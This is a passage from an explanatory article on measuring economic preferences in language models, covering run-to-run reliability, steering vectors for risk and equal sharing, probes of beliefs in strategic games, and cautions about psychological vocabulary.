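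Low reliability causes a different problem. Claude 4.1 Opus was competent, but each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A model that scored 0.02 in four runs out of five and 0.9 in the fifth would have about the same mean and the same reliability. Someone who relied on the mean of 0.19 would expect a mild compromise every time, when such a model would usually equalise pay and occasionally maximise revenue. The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation across runs, which can hardly fall below 0.5, so 0.65 is a poor result. (It is also a different quantity from the reliability in the square-root rule.)

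Fish and colleagues also tested whether the patience scores stay the same when the prompt changes. Across 36 versions of the prompt that gave the user different names, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, and the name had no significant effect. This test is easy to pass, because a new name changes the prompt far less than the rewordings that shifted risk aversion in other studies.

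There is also some evidence that the measured traits predict other differences between models. Developers whose models favoured equality in the task test also had models that Americans rated as leaning more towards the Democratic Party. The comparison covers only four developers, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. A better test would compare individual models and check whether the traits predict a closely related behaviour, such as how the models divide bonuses among a real team.

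### Changing a trait from the inside

Researchers can test process claims on open-weight models by changing the models' internal activity. Each layer of a network represents the input text as a long list of numbers. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that varies with a trait, add more of that pattern (called a steering vector) while the model is answering, and check whether its choices change.

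In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived such a vector from choices. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct made 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. The gamble it picked stayed for the next question, and a new random gamble replaced the other. If the model's choices follow a softmax-type rule, each kind of gamble appears among its picks in proportion to its appeal, so the picks show the model's preferences. Zhu and colleagues then recorded the network's activity as it judged each gamble and used regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted these preferences.

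Adding this pattern made the model take more risks in four classic gambles, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector based on the difference between words for risk and words for safety had little effect on these choices. The vectors derived from choices also shifted the model's ratings of 150 real risks, such as bungee jumping, and the text it wrote about them.

These results show that risk-related activity can affect answers well outside the original gambles, but not that Gemma has a single internal risk preference. Each layer has its own vector, and the most effective layer was 39 for choices and 8 for ratings. Zhu and colleagues also derived a second set of vectors by asking the model how much it would pay for each gamble. The correlation between the two sets was −0.63 in layer 1 and 0.64 in layer 41. Two measures of the same trait should agree more closely, although this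 type of regression can select different numbers that carry the same information. The researchers say the link between behaviour and internal activity needs further work.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for smaller components. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the dictator game as "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". It gave away 49.1% of the money under the generous description, 22.1% under the selfish one and 46.4% with neither. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, to find the features that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. They kept the 2,048 features whose differences were largest and consistent across nine pairs of prompts.

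They then sorted features by the kind of benchmark question that activated them. "System 1" features were relatively more active on quick judgements, and "System 2" features on problems with several steps. To test the features' influence, they ran the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those from the selfish prompt.

| Features replaced | Fall in giving (percentage points) |
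|---|---|
| System 2 | 10.3 |
| System 1 | 1.0 |
| Random set of the remaining features | 0.6 |

The two prompts differ by 27 points, so replacing only the System 2 features closed more than a third of the gap. This is stronger evidence than a steering effect alone, because the comparison with random features shows that the choice of features matters.

A steering vector built from both groups of features also worked in other games without any persona. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money to a partner who might return some. Adding the vector raised this share to 43.2%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 2.8%. The vector had almost no effect on three numerical reasoning puzzles, so it doesn't change every number the model writes. But those puzzles have correct answers, which leaves less room for an effect than an open-ended question such as how much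 to spend on lunch.

"Equal sharing" may be a better name than "altruism" for what the vector changes. Adding the vector moved dictator-game gifts towards an equal split and raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. A preference for equal shares would explain both changes, but an altruist who cares about the proposer's payoff should accept smaller offers. Zhang and colleagues treat the System 1 and System 2 labels as descriptions of when features are active, and do not claim that Llama thinks as people do.

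### Beliefs that don't reach the action

In games, a poor choice can come from a wrong belief about the opponent or from failure to act on a correct one, and choices alone rarely show which. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Probes are simple regressions that estimate a hidden fact from the network's activity. The hidden facts included an opponent's strategy in a repeated two-action game and an opponent's card in a form of poker. In four of five cases, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the models' own answers to a direct question.

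The models made poor use of this information. In the two-action games, a player who gave the best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal payoffs. One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama-style one-letter answers often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was best, its probability was lower and varied widely.

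A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also used the probes' patterns as steering vectors. Steering towards a different opponent strategy moved the models' play towards the matching response in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The belief therefore influences the action, but only weakly. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of an internal belief than it seems, because a regression on the information in the prompt estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. Counting the opponent's past moves would probably have led to similar gains. In GPT-5.4 mini, for which the researchers had to rely on stated beliefs, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared with two actions and returned with three.

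*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tracked a model's beliefs through its written reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers interrupted the model, asked which strategy it faced and what it would do, and measured the probability of each answer. Changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended action better than the reverse. The belief settled after 29% of the reasoning against a partner that always defected and after 88% against tit-for-tat. The intended action settled only after 98%.

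Reasoning helped against the other four strategies but hurt against tit-for-tat, where the probability of the best action fell from 0.71 before the reasoning to 0.35 after it. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier and then changed its mind. In many rounds it mistook a reciprocating partner for one who always defects, which a researcher who saw only the moves might misread as selfishness or an unwillingness to forgive. The mistake is partly excusable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after long mutual defection a tit-for-tat player looks the same as one who always defects.

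Tirapongprasert and colleagues also translated activity in earlier layers into the words it made more likely. In 73.9% of rounds, words related to exploitation appeared there but never in the written reasoning. For words related to punishment, the figure was 70.6%. These results are suggestive at most, because the method lists 20 candidate words at every position of a long text, which gives a word many chances to appear once. The researchers also did not test whether removing these concepts changed the choices, and they studied only one mid-sized model.

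### Does the vocabulary assume too much?

Loss aversion in people involves how losses feel, and a language model has no money to lose. Lin warns of measurement phantoms, statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological traits. Anxiety, for instance, presupposes a lasting self, an experience of time and a body that threats can harm. A model may still agree that it worries about the future, because such sentences are common in its training text. Lin calls this mechanistic substitution, where the process behind the answer differs from the one the test assumes. Lin's example is a report that GPT models had human-like moral preferences. Later researchers reversed many of these preferences by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

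A related objection is that the experiment measures a character evoked by the prompt. In the dictator game, the word "selfish" more than halved the amount Llama gave away. Leaving out the persona doesn't solve the problem, because the model may then play the helpful assistant it was trained to be. Without a persona, Llama gave about as much as it did with a generous one.

One reply is that a parameter only places behaviour on a known scale. A loss aversion of 1.8 means that the model's choices resemble those of an equation with this value, and the model need not feel any aversion. The exploration study described earlier treats its parameters as projections in this sense.

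The reply works for summaries, provided that the equation fits. Suppose a model values every gamble at its average payoff minus 10 dollars, whatever the size of the gamble. A researcher who doesn't know this rule offers the model gambles with a 50% chance of winning a prize and fits the utility function $x^{\alpha}$ to its choices.

| Prize | Average payoff | Sure amount the model finds equally good | Fitted curvature $\alpha$ |
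|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 490 | 0.97 |

The model follows one rule throughout, but it looks strongly risk-averse with small prizes and nearly risk-neutral with large ones. Each estimate accurately summarizes the choices it is based on but poorly predicts choices with the other prizes. This concern applies to language models, because Zhu and colleagues found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory reproduced the shape of Gemma's preference map. A measurement can also reach the top of its scale. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which keeps showing its highest reading. Something similar happens when the estimate of choice precision is stuck at the maximum that the fit allows.

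The reply does not support the associations that come with a human term. If a person is loss-averse in a laboratory, data from other people may give an economist grounds to expect certain choices about insurance or shares. Those expectations don't carry over to a language model with the same score, so the researcher has to test them again.

A researcher who calls the parameter a projection gives up the process claim. The steering studies do more to answer the objection, because they show that changing some internal activity can change the relevant choices in several tasks. This comes close to meeting the second half of Borsboom's standard, that changes in the trait cause changes in the score. The studies don't establish whether the same activity explains the model's ordinary choices. To test this, a researcher could measure the activity without steering, across many wordings of the tasks,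 and see whether it predicts when the model gives more or takes a risk.

The objection that the prompt evokes a character is decisive only against claims about what the model is like under every prompt. The sensible response is to treat the prompt as part of what the experiment measures, since a company that uses a model with a particular system prompt wants to know how that combination behaves.

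Lin proposes replacing human traits with computational analogues, which play the same role in explanations but don't imply a human mechanism. For loss aversion, this could be the ratio of gain to loss at which a model starts to accept even-chance gambles. Sobotka and colleagues similarly define "belief" as an estimate of a hidden fact in the game.

### Wording the conclusion

A researcher can build up the conclusion in steps and stop where the evidence stops.

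1. Describe the observation first. Name the model version, the system prompt, the task, the response format and whether the model reasoned before answering.
2. Check consistency, competence and reliability. If one of them fails, report the failure as the result and don't interpret the score.
3. Report the parameter together with its equation, its uncertainty and the range of payoffs behind it.
4. Extend the claim only to wordings and tasks that the study used to test predictions, and say how much better the predictions were than a simple baseline.
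5. Compare the model with people only if people did the same task.
6. Mention an internal process only after an intervention with a suitable control, and name the process after what the intervention changed.
7. Replace each psychological term with its definition in the study. If the sentence now claims less than before, keep the new version.

The table applies these steps to an imaginary model, Model X, that passed the checks in step 2.

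| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Mixed gambles in one prompt | "With this prompt, Model X accepted most even-chance gambles once the gain was about 1.8 times the loss." |
| The same ratio in ten wordings, some of them held out | "The ratio was stable across ten wordings of the task." |
| Accurate forecasts in an insurance task | "The estimate also predicted Model X's insurance choices better than its average rate of buying insurance did." |
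| Steering changes both tasks, and random vectors of equal size don't | "Activity along this vector can change how Model X responds to possible losses in both tasks." |

None of this evidence would support the sentence "Model X hates losing money". A report can use "Model X is loss-averse" as shorthand if it defines "loss-averse" by the ratio and names the tasks.
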